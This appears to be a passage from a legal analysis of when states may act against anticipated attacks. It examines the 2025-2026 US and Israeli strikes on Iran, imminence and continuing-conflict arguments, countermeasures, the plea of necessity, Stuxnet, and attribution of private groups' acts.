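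In January 2026 Iranian forces killed thousands of protesters, and President Trump threatened to intervene. His envoys then negotiated with Iran over its nuclear program. On February 28, while those talks were still open, the United States and Israel attacked Iran together and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The White House (2026) reported to Congress that the American targets included missile sites, air defenses, command posts and Iran's means of laying naval mines. Iran attacked Israel and several Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz. According to D'Alessandra's *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (2026), the war had killed nearly 2,000 people across the region by late March.

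By late May the two sides had a shaky ceasefire, and AP's *US and Iranian negotiators reach tentative deal to extend ceasefire* (2026) described a plan to extend it by 60 days. After more fighting, they agreed in late June to halt attacks again, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. In early November the strait was still closed, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and Qatari mediators were working on a draft deal, according to *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish* (2026). Trump called new American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

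Iran would have trouble taking the legal dispute to court. It sued the United States over the oil platforms under a 1955 treaty, but the United States announced in 2018 that it was withdrawing from that treaty. The International Criminal Court cannot prosecute American, Israeli or Iranian leaders for aggression without a referral from the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

### What the governments told the Security Council

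Israel's UN ambassador and foreign minister wrote to the Council four days after Israel's first attack. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025*, Danon and Sa'ar (2025) described an "existential and imminent threat" from Iran's nuclear and missile programs. They claimed that Iran had secretly accelerated its work on a nuclear weapon and planned to produce 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. They also referred to an "ongoing armed conflict" and the threat of further missile attacks, but did not mention Article 51.

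In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), the US Mission to the UN relied mainly on collective self-defense of Israel. The mission did not use the word "imminent". It wrote about the danger of Iran "obtaining and using a nuclear weapon" and about a "potential nuclear device". It also reported that the strikes had "advanced vital United States interests", which is a political reason and not a ground for self-defense.

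After the 2026 attack, the United States claimed individual self-defense as well. The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) called the operation the latest stage of an "ongoing international armed conflict" that the United States had already reported in June 2025. But the June letter described a conflict between Iran and Israel. In that letter, the United States accused Iran of attacking Americans but did not say that the two countries were at war. The March letter also listed keeping the Strait of Hormuz open among the operation's aims, although Iran closed the strait only after the attack.

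In a letter in March, the United States wrote that any analysis of "imminence, gravity and scope" must take account of Iran's conduct over decades, but it did not state that an Iranian attack had been imminent. Israel sent its own letter the same day. *The attack on Iran at the UN* (Meletis, 2026) reports that Israel claimed Iran's weapons would soon have reached a point where Israel could no longer defend itself effectively.

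The State Department's legal adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published the fullest American explanation, *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), on April 21, almost two months into the war. He relied on the claim that the war with Iran had never ended, and wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence".

### Whether an Iranian attack was imminent

Iran could have fired missiles at Israel or at American bases at any time, and it had attacked Israel directly in April and October 2024. But it had no nuclear weapon. In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the American director of national intelligence, told Congress that her agencies did not believe Iran was building one. Israel claimed to have newer intelligence. According to press reports that Cohen and Shany cited, it had learned that Iran was making final preparations to test the assembly of a weapon.

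Israel has not published most of this intelligence. Even if accurate, it was evidence that Iran meant to build a weapon, and a government that builds a weapon may never decide to use it. Iranian leaders had often threatened to destroy Israel, but some of the threats were conditional. In May 2025, for example, the army's commander promised a "decisive strike" if Israel made "another mistake".

Israel's UN ambassador also said that Iran was planning a new attack on several fronts in the near future. This was closer to a traditional claim of anticipatory self-defense and would explain the strikes on missile launchers better than the strikes on nuclear plants. But Israel published no order, date or evidence of preparations that other states could check. A group of UN human rights experts quoted in *Airstrikes on Iran* (Mekay, 2025) found "no evidence whatsoever" that Iran was about to attack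 Israel or the United States with a nuclear weapon. *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (Opinio Juris, 2025) reached the same conclusion about attacks of any kind.

The claim was weaker in 2026 because the earlier bombing had set back the nuclear program. Shortly before the February attack, Secretary of State Marco Rubio acknowledged that Iran was not enriching uranium, though he thought it was trying to regain the ability. Trump warned of missiles that could soon reach the United States, but Gabbard testified in March that Iran could begin to develop such a missile before 2035 if it chose to. The head of the US National Counterterrorism Center resigned that month and wrote that Iran had posed "no imminent threat to our nation", as Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* recounts. On the public evidence, neither attack meets the *Caroline* formula, and the State Department's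 decision not to rely on imminence is hard to explain if it had a good case for it.

### Israel's last window of opportunity

Israel had a better argument in June 2025 under the last-window test. Israeli official Gilad Noam used the phrase "last window of opportunity" in the Security Council, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces immediate threat, Operation Rising Lion was last resort*. The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense* considered the nuclear program Israel's best legal argument for acting when it did.

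Brandis's test concerns the last chance to stop an attack to which the enemy is already committed. Danon and Sa'ar instead described the last window "to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". Israel's version can be met even if Iran has not decided to attack or finished a weapon.

Rubinstein defended this broader version in a footnote, arguing that a state facing an openly hostile government cannot be required to wait until a nuclear missile is ready to launch, because by then it may be unable to defend itself. The argument is a serious one, since Israel is a small country within minutes of Iran's missiles, and a single mistake about Iran's intentions could be fatal. But accepting it would let almost any state bomb the nuclear program of a sufficiently hostile rival. The Security Council condemned a very similar claim after the attack on Osirak, and Iran cited that resolution in its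 complaint to the UN, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to 'condemn' Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

Israel had a stronger case for striking Iran than it had for striking Osirak. In 1981 the International Atomic Energy Agency was satisfied with its inspections in Iraq, but on June 12, 2025, its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. By the agency's count, Iran has 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a short technical step from the 90 percent used in weapons. Iran had also fired hundreds of missiles at Israel the year before. These facts justified alarm and pressure on Iran, but they did not show that Iran had decided to launch a nuclear attack.

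The timing also depended partly on Israel's own opportunities. Cohen and Shany noted that Israel had damaged Iran's air defenses in October 2024 and would lose this advantage once Iran repaired them. Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in the region, was too weak to retaliate heavily, and Trump's 60-day deadline for the nuclear talks had just expired. These were good military reasons to attack in June. They support the legal argument only if Iran was committed to attacking Israel and Israel would have had no later chance to stop it.

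By February 2026 Israel was claiming for a second time that it had almost no time left to act. It could fairly argue that the first attack had given it more time, which was now running out, but it would have to show what Iran had rebuilt and how quickly. According to Just Security, the timing of the joint attack reportedly depended on an opportunity to kill Khamenei. That opportunity, like the one to kill Soleimani in 2020, was not necessarily the last chance to prevent an attack.

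### Whether the war had already begun

The best case for the strikes is that they were part of a defensive war already under way. A country fighting such a war does not need a new legal justification for every bombing raid. If Iran had started a war with Israel before June 2025 and that war was still going on, Israel could attack without showing that another Iranian attack was imminent.

Cohen and Shany based this argument on three facts. Groups that Iran armed and supported had been attacking Israel since October 2023. Iran had itself launched two large missile attacks on Israel in 2024. Its leaders continued to threaten more. Cohen and Shany thought it artificial to treat each quiet period as peace and each new attack as the start of a separate war. They accepted that Israel's use of force still had to be necessary and proportionate, but thought a state already at war should have more freedom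 to act before its enemy escalates.

Other defenders of the strikes would leave the law on resort to force out of the analysis. An article on the legal website Lawfare gave the example of a tank parked far behind the front, which threatens nobody at that moment but is still a lawful target under the law of war. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, published a similar argument that relied on Iran's control of Hezbollah. Israel has officially adopted the continuing-conflict theory. The IDF's *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026) denies that the 2026 operation started a new war.

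The main objection is that these arguments confuse the law of war with the law on resort to force. Just Security pointed out that Russia had been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but that this did not make its 2022 invasion lawful. This convincingly answers the argument about the parked tank. It is weaker against Cohen and Shany, who argued that Iran had started the conflict and that Israel's use of force still had to meet the conditions of self-defense.

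A problem with their theory is its test for when a war ends, which they took from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Under that test, a conflict between states continues until the likelihood of renewed hostilities "can reasonably be discarded". The test helps to decide how long the law of war continues to apply, including its protections for prisoners and civilians, and it makes sense to be slow to withdraw those protections. But if the same test also preserves a right to attack, long-standing enemies may never need a new justification for attacking each other. North and South Korea, for example, have had an armistice since 1953 but no peace treaty.

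The Security Council has twice resisted this kind of reasoning. In 1951 Egypt argued that it was still at war with Israel and could therefore stop ships in the Suez Canal that were bound for Israel. The Council answered that after more than two years of armistice, neither side could reasonably claim to be an active belligerent. In 1981 Israel told the Council that Iraq considered itself at war with Israel, but the Council still condemned the attack on Osirak. The Iranian case differs because the fighting was much more recent.

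It is also unclear who started the conflict. Some writers date it from 2018, when Israel first attacked Iranian forces in Syria. Iran described its April 2024 missile attack as retaliation for an Israeli strike on its officers in Damascus. Only the side defending itself can benefit from the theory, and Iran also claims to be that side. The *Letter dated 16 June 2025* (2025) from Iran's Mission to the UN invoked Article 51 for Iran's response to Israel.

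The theory gave Israel a respectable but not clearly winning argument in June 2025, when groups allied with Iran were still firing at it. The argument was much weaker by February 2026, because Israel had reached ceasefires with Iran in June and Hamas in October, and the fighting had stopped or sharply declined. Cohen and Shany themselves wrote that these changes made the new operation harder to justify. Pete Hegseth, the American defense secretary, had announced in June 2025 that the bombing had led to "the end of the 12-day war".

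Rubinstein replied that nobody had agreed to end the conflict and that all three countries had kept preparing for more fighting. He also argued that a state should not lose its right of self-defense by trying to negotiate. That is true, but a state that stops fighting keeps its right to respond if the enemy attacks again. Rubinstein was claiming a broader right to resume the war whenever talks failed. If other states accepted this, a ceasefire would give neither side much legal protection from the other.

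### Past attacks and Iran's allies

Both American letters also relied on Iran's earlier attacks. In March the United States listed the 1979 seizure of its Tehran embassy, the 1983 bombing of the Marine barracks in Lebanon, which killed 241 American service members, and more than 100 attacks on its forces in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. *Israel and America's legal case for self defense*, an opinion piece, suggested counting a series of coordinated attacks together even if none was grave enough alone.

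Counting attacks together may help show that they were grave enough, but not that they were still going on. The most recent dated attacks on Americans in the March letter were from 2024. The United States and Iran settled the hostage crisis in the Algiers Accords of 1981, and Just Security noted that American lawyers did not use the crisis to justify the attacks on Iranian ships and oil platforms in 1987 and 1988.

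The United States and Israel would also have to connect Iran to its allies' actions. Under the Nicaragua judgment, supplying weapons is not an armed attack. Rubinstein claimed that Iran had directed some of the groups' operations and taken part in others. Danon and Sa'ar wrote that Iran was "substantially involved" in attacks on Israel, a phrase that closely follows the UN's 1974 definition of aggression. Cohen and Shany found this plausible for several groups but thought Iran's link to Hamas was weaker.

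Israel's claim was stronger than America's in June 2025 because Hamas and the Houthis were still firing rockets at it almost every day. But Israel still had to justify its strikes on Iran as a defense against those attacks. Marko Milanovic, who thought the June attack was almost certainly illegal, could not see how an occasional missile from Hezbollah or the Houthis made it necessary and proportionate to bomb nuclear plants and kill Iran's military leaders. Cohen and Shany answered that a defender may consider how much more dangerous the enemy is becoming. This makes the nuclear program relevant again, along with the uncertainty about whether Iran would use a weapon.

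### Defending Israel

The American claim to be defending Israel could be no stronger than Israel's own claim of self-defense. In its letters, the United States did not identify a particular Iranian attack, under way or imminent, that the strikes would stop. It would also have been wise to check Israel's intelligence carefully in June 2025, since Gabbard had given Congress a different assessment three months before.

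Israel also had to ask for help. The June 2025 letter mentioned "close coordination" with Israel and the March 2026 letter "close cooperation", but neither mentioned a request. Rubinstein wrote in April that the United States was fighting at Israel's request. Israel probably had asked, given how closely the two governments worked together, but an adviser would normally want the first letter to mention the request.

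### Rubio's argument about Iran's response

On March 2, 2026, Rubio gave reporters a different explanation. He said the United States had expected Israel to attack Iran, and Iran would then have attacked American forces. "We were not going to sit there and absorb a blow before we responded," he said. Trump contradicted him within hours, and Rubio later retracted the claim. The claim does not appear in the American letter to the Security Council, but Rubio had reportedly made a similar argument to congressional leaders before the war.

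In Just Security's *Double Preemption, Imminence, and the U.S. Attack Against Iran*, the Israeli law professor Eliav Lieblich examined whether the argument could ever work. In his hypothetical, C is about to attack B, and B threatens to respond by attacking A, which has nothing to do with C's plan. Lieblich thought A might in theory be justified in striking B first, at least if C's attack was lawful and A had solid information about it. But A would have to predict the decisions of two governments instead of one, and either might change its mind, so he doubted the law should recognize such a right.

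If A is helping C, the argument fails even in theory. A could avoid B's response by ending its help or persuading C not to attack, so it has no need to strike B. The United States had planned the operation with Israel for months and supplied intelligence for the strike on Khamenei. As Israel's largest arms supplier, it also had considerable influence over whether Israel attacked.

Rubio's argument would have added little even if the facts had supported it better. If Israel was acting lawfully, the United States could have joined in as its ally. If not, Iran could lawfully defend itself against any state that took part in the attack, including the United States. D'Alessandra also doubted that protecting Americans had been the main purpose. The State Department did not tell Americans to leave fourteen countries in the region until four days after the strikes began.

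### Open talks and expanding aims

Negotiations were under way before both attacks. In June 2025, Israel struck two days before American and Iranian officials were due to meet in Oman. In February 2026, the Omani mediators expected technical talks the following week. The United States claimed each time that peaceful means were exhausted because Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith. Iran may well have been stalling, but without evidence of an imminent attack, the United States could not easily explain why it could not wait another week.

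The American strikes of June 2025 are the easiest to defend as proportionate, if the United States had any right to use force, because it hit three nuclear sites and then stopped. A paper in *JUSTICE*, a legal journal, similarly argued that Israel ended its June operation once it judged that it had neutralized the nuclear threat "for the time being". But a state that uses force to remove a future capability may want to do so again whenever its enemy rebuilds.

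The aims in 2026 were much broader. The United States set out to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy, and Trump told Congress that American forces would be ready to act until Iran's government "ceases being a threat". Rubinstein argued that a state facing repeated attacks may use enough force to end the conflict decisively. The argument has some merit if the attacks are continuing and smaller responses have failed, but it sets no clear limit on a war fought to prevent attacks that might come later.

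### How governments reacted

An exact count of governments for and against the strikes would be misleading, because many commented on the danger from Iran or called for restraint without discussing the law. Their public statements still show a rough pattern.

In June 2025, states including Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates strongly condemned Israel's attack. In July, the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, China, India, Russia and Iran itself, declared that the strikes on Iran violated international law and the UN Charter. India's position was less firm than the declaration suggests, since it had distanced itself from a similar statement by the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation in June.

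The leaders of the Group of Seven, including the American president, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. This was political support, but a government can affirm that right without accepting that a particular attack was self-defense. French President Emmanuel Macron said openly that the American strikes had no legal framework, though he saw "legitimacy" in neutralizing Iran's nuclear facilities.

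Several American allies were more critical in 2026. Spain restricted its military cooperation, and Canada called the strikes inconsistent with international law after first expressing some sympathy for them. South Africa rejected any right to act first. Britain at first refused to lend its bases and later justified its help only as a defense of the Gulf states. According to D'Alessandra, twenty-two countries offered help with shipping or bases, but only to escort ships after the fighting or for defensive operations.

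Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported that 136 countries had co-sponsored the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, which condemned Iran's attacks on Qatar and its neighbors. Co-sponsoring the resolution did not mean endorsing the American and Israeli attack, because a government could consistently believe that the February strikes were illegal and that Iran had no right to respond by bombing hotels and airports in the Gulf.

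### Whether the strikes changed the rule

The strikes have probably not changed the law on when a state may act first. A new customary rule requires states to claim a right and other states to accept it. The United States presented its 2026 attack mainly as part of an existing war and expressly did not rely on imminence, so states that tolerated the attack did not accept a wider meaning of "imminent". Israel came closer to claiming a new right when it argued that it had a last chance to stop Iran from acquiring a nuclear weapon, but it combined this with other arguments, and many governments rejected its attack.

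Macron's statement does not support a new right either, because a government that calls an attack legitimate but without legal basis is making an exception for political reasons and leaving the rule in place. D'Alessandra reported that some scholars see the muted criticism as a sign that states may come to accept force for "self-preservation" against certain threats. Such acceptance would require governments to start saying that this force is lawful, and few have.

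The continuing-conflict theory may have more influence, because a government can use it without asking for changes to the rules on imminence. The analyst Khachatryan warned that China, Russia, India and others were watching, and that "every precedent accepted becomes a precedent available". India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 and stopped without a peace treaty. By Rubinstein's reasoning, whichever of them was defending itself could claim the war never ended and attack again without waiting for a new threat.

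## What states may do short of force

When force would be unlawful, the easiest alternatives to justify are unfriendly acts that break no rule. An alternative that would normally be unlawful needs an excuse, either that the other side broke the law first or that the state had no other way to avert a grave peril.

### Unfriendly acts that break no rule

Lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act "retorsion". Common examples are expelling diplomats, refusing visas, cutting off aid and stopping weapons sales. No state has a general right to another's aid, goods or hospitality, so a state does not have to wait for another to do something wrong before taking these steps. If state A suspects that state B wants to build missiles, A can stop selling B the parts without proving that an attack is imminent.

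In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced computer chips to China because it feared their military use, not because China had used them unlawfully. The main legal risk was breaching a trade treaty. China complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), and the United States replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. WTO rules contain a security exception, but in 2019 a panel held that it could review whether a government had met the exception's conditions.

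Other treaties can also prohibit measures short of force, as a treaty of friendship did with the American embargo on Nicaragua. A visa ban is usually lawful, but the United States agreed in 1947 to admit foreign delegates to the UN in New York.

CCDCOE's *Scenario 17*, a worked example from the NATO-linked center behind the *Tallinn Manual*, applies these rules to a group of allies. Military hackers from state B disrupt state A's hospitals, trains and courts, and A asks its allies to freeze the hackers' assets and ban them from traveling. The allies may do this together if they respect the hackers' human rights and any immunities or treaty rights.

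Governments disagree about whether broad economic sanctions are lawful. In its 2026 position paper on cyber activities, Slovenia distinguished sanctions from the coercion that makes an intervention unlawful. But the UN General Assembly regularly adopts resolutions against "unilateral coercive measures", over the opposition of most Western governments. Freezing a foreign central bank's reserves is legally riskier still because it may infringe the foreign state's immunity, so a government that does this should have a second legal justification ready.

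### Why countermeasures need a breach first

That second justification is usually a countermeasure, a non-forcible and otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop its own breach. In 1978, for example, France refused to let Pan Am passengers off a plane in Paris in a dispute over flights through London. The United States moved to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles, and an arbitral tribunal held that the United States was entitled to do so.

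The usual statement of the conditions is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts* (2001). Article 22 provides the excuse, and Articles 49 to 53 limit it. If B has broken a duty to A, A must:

- aim the countermeasure at B, and use it to obtain compliance or reparation, not to punish
- keep it proportionate to the injury
- choose, as far as possible, something it can later reverse
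- first call on B to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, although it may skip the notice if the matter is urgent
- stop once B has complied

A countermeasure must not involve force, violate fundamental human rights or infringe the inviolability of diplomats. It also cannot come before the breach it responds to. Austria applied this timing rule to cyber operations in a 2024 position reproduced in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures*, writing that the law of state responsibility cannot justify planting a logic bomb in another state's network before that state has done anything wrong.

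Preparing to break the law is not necessarily a breach. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build dams on the Danube together, but Hungary stopped work in 1989. Czechoslovakia then built a diversion on its own territory and dammed the river in October 1992. In the *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), the International Court of Justice found that the damming was unlawful but the earlier construction was not, because Czechoslovakia could still have abandoned the plan. The court also rejected the diversion as a countermeasure because, although Hungary had broken the treaty, taking most of the river's water was not a proportionate response.

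A breach may come long before an attack. If B threatens to bomb A unlawfully, the threat itself violates Article 2(4) of the UN Charter. B may also break an arms control treaty or expel inspectors it had agreed to admit. A could then suspend some of its own obligations to B, even if the attack were months away or uncertain. An adviser who cannot establish imminence should therefore check whether B has already breached an obligation to A.

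State A also has to be right about the breach. CCDCOE notes that a state that acts on an unfounded accusation may itself be responsible for an unlawful act. Mistaken blame is a serious danger in cyberspace, where attackers can pose as someone else. Canada requires "reasonable grounds" for blaming another state, while the Czech Republic requires "sufficient certainty". Neither country thinks a government must publish all its evidence.

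Brazil doubts that all of the commission's rules on countermeasures reflect customary law, and thinks powerful states could abuse them. GCSP's *Countermeasures in Cyberspace* reports that European and Chinese scholars agreed that countermeasures have a basis in customary law, but disagreed about the conditions for using them online.

### Whether other states may join in

Allies can impose lawful sanctions together, but it is much less clear whether they may break their own obligations to state B because B has wronged state A. In *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, Delerue distinguishes two kinds of countermeasure that governments often confuse. A "third-party countermeasure" is a response to the breach of a duty owed to a group of states or to all states, such as the ban on aggression. A "collective countermeasure" is taken at the victim's request,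 whatever duty the other state has broken.

The commission's Article 54 preserves the right of states other than the victim to take "lawful measures" against serious wrongs to the wider community, but leaves open whether these include countermeasures. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that only the alleged victims, not the United States, could have taken countermeasures against Nicaragua. Delerue points out that the American measures involved force, and that the court might have decided differently about peaceful measures requested by a victim.

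By June 2025, 33 states had published positions on international law in cyberspace, but Delerue found that only 11 had addressed countermeasures by states other than the victim:

- Estonia called for collective countermeasures in 2019, and in 2021 wrote as if the law already allowed them.
- Costa Rica accepts both types. Ireland also appears to, though its wording does not clearly separate them.
- Austria, Colombia and Poland accept third-party countermeasures.
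- France rejects collective countermeasures, and Canada sees too little state practice to support them.
- New Zealand is open to collective countermeasures in limited circumstances.
- Denmark considers the question unsettled, and Britain has only suggested that the law might accommodate a victim's call for help.

The other 22 states, including the United States, took no position, and neither did the European Union or the African Union. More governments have since published their views. According to an analysis described in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, 17 NATO members had their own positions by early 2026. The analysis found broad agreement on countermeasures in general, with the caveat that silence on an issue should not be treated as agreement.

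Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that the present rule is unfair to weaker states. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025), in *Police Your Own*, point to vast differences in cyber capability, which make outside help valuable to vulnerable states. Estonia also drew a comparison with collective self-defense. It does seem odd that a state may bomb an attacker to defend the victim of an armed attack, but may not break a trade agreement with a wrongdoer to help the victim of a lesser wrong. However, armed attacks are rare, while states often accuse one another of lesser breaches, so a broad right to join in could turn many small disputes into large ones.

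Chatham House's *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* (2024) seems right that there is currently not enough evidence of a right to take third-party countermeasures, though support has grown since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The paper also finds that a state that has not been injured, directly or indirectly, may not take countermeasures on the victim's behalf. It may, within limits, help the victim take its own. C could therefore lend A engineers and software while A decides what to do to B. This would be less convincing as help if C's officers chose the target and carried out the operation.

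*The Countermeasures of Others* (Jackson and Paddeu, 2024) notes the extensive debate over Western governments giving seized Russian state assets to Ukraine as a countermeasure. A government can lift a freeze when Russia complies, but it would be much harder to return money that Ukraine has already spent. A transfer is therefore difficult to reconcile with the preference for reversible measures.

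### The plea of necessity

A state can plead necessity even when the state affected by its actions has done nothing wrong. Suppose malware is about to shut down hospitals in state A, and A can stop it only by breaking into a server in state C. C knows nothing about the malware, and nobody there answers A's calls. A has no basis for a countermeasure against C, but it may be able to plead necessity, even without knowing who wrote the malware. It might still have to compensate C for any damage.

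Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state can plead necessity for breaking an international obligation only if it faces a "grave and imminent peril" to an essential interest and breaking the obligation is the only way to protect that interest. The breach must not seriously harm an essential interest of any state owed the obligation or of the international community. A state also cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the danger or if the obligation rules out necessity as an excuse.

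The commission's commentary cites the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil before it reached the coast, and no government protested. Britain was responding to pollution from an abandoned ship, so the case is not a precedent for bombing another state's territory.

Hungary relied on necessity in the Danube case. It claimed that the dams would damage the environment and Budapest's drinking water, though some of this harm might be many years away. The judges accepted that protecting the environment could be an essential interest. In paragraph 54, they also accepted that a distant peril might be "imminent" if it was still "certain and inevitable". But the possibility of harm was not enough, and Hungary had not shown that the harm was certain.

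Hungary also had alternatives. It could have added gravel to the river to slow erosion of the bed, and treated the water for Budapest. Hungary had agreed to speed up the project only three months before stopping work, so the judges held that it had helped create the situation it complained about.

Under both paragraph 54 and the last-window test for self-defense, a distant danger can count as imminent. But the judges were discussing a dam, whose effects engineers can try to predict. A hostile government's decision to attack next year will rarely be certain and inevitable in the same way.

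A government also cannot use the plea of necessity to escape the limits on self-defense. Article 26 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility rules out any excuse for breaching a peremptory rule, such as the ban on aggression. Without that rule, a state that could not show an armed attack could instead defend a bombing as "necessary." The commission also explains in its commentary that Article 25, the necessity provision, is not meant to cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate.

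Some lawyers would allow a small, brief use of force that falls short of aggression, but Slovenia's government treats the whole ban on force in Article 2(4) as peremptory. Belgium invoked necessity in 1999 to defend NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, but the International Court of Justice never ruled on the argument because it later dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

### Where Stuxnet fits

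Stuxnet, the malware that targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, caused physical damage without a missile or a bomb. Press reports attributed it to the United States and Israel, but neither government has acknowledged responsibility.

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) used inspectors' reports to estimate the damage Stuxnet may have done. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials said up to 10 percent could fail in an ordinary year, but these failures seemed to occur over a much shorter period.

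Stuxnet's code contained instructions to speed up the centrifuge motors for 15 minutes, close to the speed at which a centrifuge would break, and to slow them down for 50 minutes about 27 days later. It also shut off the warnings that might have alerted the operators. Albright and colleagues could not rule out faulty parts as the cause of the breakdowns, or confirm that the plant used the equipment Stuxnet was designed to control. By February 2011 they thought Stuxnet had probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges, Dawn reported. But it had not stopped Iran from accumulating enriched uranium, according to the Iran Times.

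If Stuxnet broke the centrifuges, it was probably a use of force, as the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed. A bomb that destroyed 1,000 centrifuges would clearly be one, and Slovenia wrote that cyber operations causing physical damage "would ordinarily qualify". Iran's president at the time, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged problems with only "a limited number" of centrifuges, which may have eased the pressure on Iran to respond.

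Destroying another state's equipment without its consent is normally unlawful, so Stuxnet was more than an unfriendly act. It is easier to defend as a countermeasure, because the International Atomic Energy Agency's board had found in 2005 that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement, and the Security Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment in 2006. But a countermeasure cannot involve force. Even if Stuxnet fell below that threshold, any state relying on this argument would have to show that it was entitled to respond to Iran's breaches. The secrecy also weakens the argument, because sabotage disguised as mechanical failure gives the other government no reason to change its policy.

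A plea of necessity would not require a prior breach by Iran, but the peril was uncertain. American intelligence agencies had concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program four years earlier. Negotiations and sanctions were also still available. The plea would also fail if the entire ban on force is peremptory. Self-defense would require an armed attack that was at least imminent, and nobody has produced evidence of one. None of these justifications fits the public facts.

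An operation that locked the plant's computers for a week and then restored them would have been easier to defend as a countermeasure. A government considering sabotage of a weapons plant or an AI project should therefore ask whether it can undo the effects. It should also compare the less destructive measures:

| Measure | Trigger | Main limits | Lawful before any wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfriendly lawful act, such as an export control or visa ban | None | Trade, investment and human rights treaties; immunities | Yes |
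| Countermeasure by the victim | The target state's breach of a duty to the victim | No force; proportionate, temporary and reversible where possible; normally a demand and notice first | No, but the breach may come before any attack |
| Third-party countermeasure | Breach of a duty owed to a group of states or to all states | Same limits as for the victim; legality disputed | No |
| Collective countermeasure | A breach and the victim's request for help | Same limits as for the victim; legality disputed | No |
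| Act under the plea of necessity | Grave and imminent peril to an essential interest | Only way to avert the peril; no serious harm to others' essential interests; no contribution to the danger; no aggressive force | Yes |

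## Acting against a company or armed group in another state

In most of the cases so far, the expected attacker was another government, but a militia, criminal gang or company could also prepare an attack. Bombing a factory that one of them runs in another state usually counts as using force against that state, because the factory is on its territory. Article 2(4) therefore usually still restricts the strike, even though it protects only states.

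### Whose territory the missiles hit

Suppose a chemical company in state B is secretly making nerve gas for an armed group that wants to attack state A. A destroys the company's plant at night, when it is empty, and announces that it has no quarrel with B. Michael Schmitt, an American specialist in the law of war, discussed such strikes in Just Security's *Attacking Drug Cartels in the Territory of Another State*. He considers the prevailing view to be that A has used force against B simply because it used force on B's territory without B's consent. On the alternative view, A has not used force against B as long as the strike stays within the strict limits of self-defense against the group. A needs a valid claim of self-defense under either view.

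Without B's consent or the Security Council's authorization, A would have to show that an armed attack was imminent and that destroying the plant was necessary to stop it. A would also have to connect the attack to B, or argue that self-defense covers attacks by private groups, and explain why B could not have dealt with the company itself.

### When a company's acts count as the state's

The rules of attribution decide when the conduct of a person, group or company counts as the conduct of a state. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, an adviser can ask four questions:

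- Is the company really an organ of the state? B answers for its army and its ministries, and it cannot avoid this by registering an army laboratory as a company.
- Does the company exercise public powers? If B gives a railway company police powers, B answers for the guards who make arrests but not for the clerks who sell tickets.
- Did the state instruct, direct or control the conduct? This covers a private firm that carries out a secret order from B's defense ministry.
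- Has the state adopted the conduct as its own? Praise is not enough, because the state must accept the act as its own.

The Berne Union's *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, from an association of export credit insurers, notes that state ownership or general control of a company is not enough to make the state responsible for the company's acts. Even if B holds 60 percent of the shares in the chemical company and appoints its chairman, A still has to connect B to the nerve gas.

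The International Court of Justice has set a high standard of control for treating an armed group's acts as those of a state. In the Nicaragua case, the United States had financed, trained and armed the contras and helped to choose their targets. The judges still refused to treat the contras' abuses as American acts, because they had no proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999, a UN war crimes tribunal proposed a looser test of "overall control" for organized armed groups, but the court declined in 2007 to use it for state responsibility.

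The usual example of adoption is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. The court did not think the militants had acted for Iran when they first broke in. But Iran became responsible for the occupation after Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and Iranian authorities continued it. Adoption is almost useless to a state that wants to strike first, because B can hardly adopt an attack that has not happened.

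Self-defense also has its own rule, from the 1974 definition of aggression, that a state can commit aggression by sending armed bands or by its "substantial involvement" in sending them. Lawyers disagree about how much involvement this requires. Schmitt thinks it takes significant control over the group or something close to a partnership.

### Whether a private group can commit an armed attack

If B has no such connection to the plan, A has to argue that a private group can commit an armed attack by itself. Article 51 allows this reading because it requires an armed attack "against a Member of the United Nations" without specifying who must carry it out.

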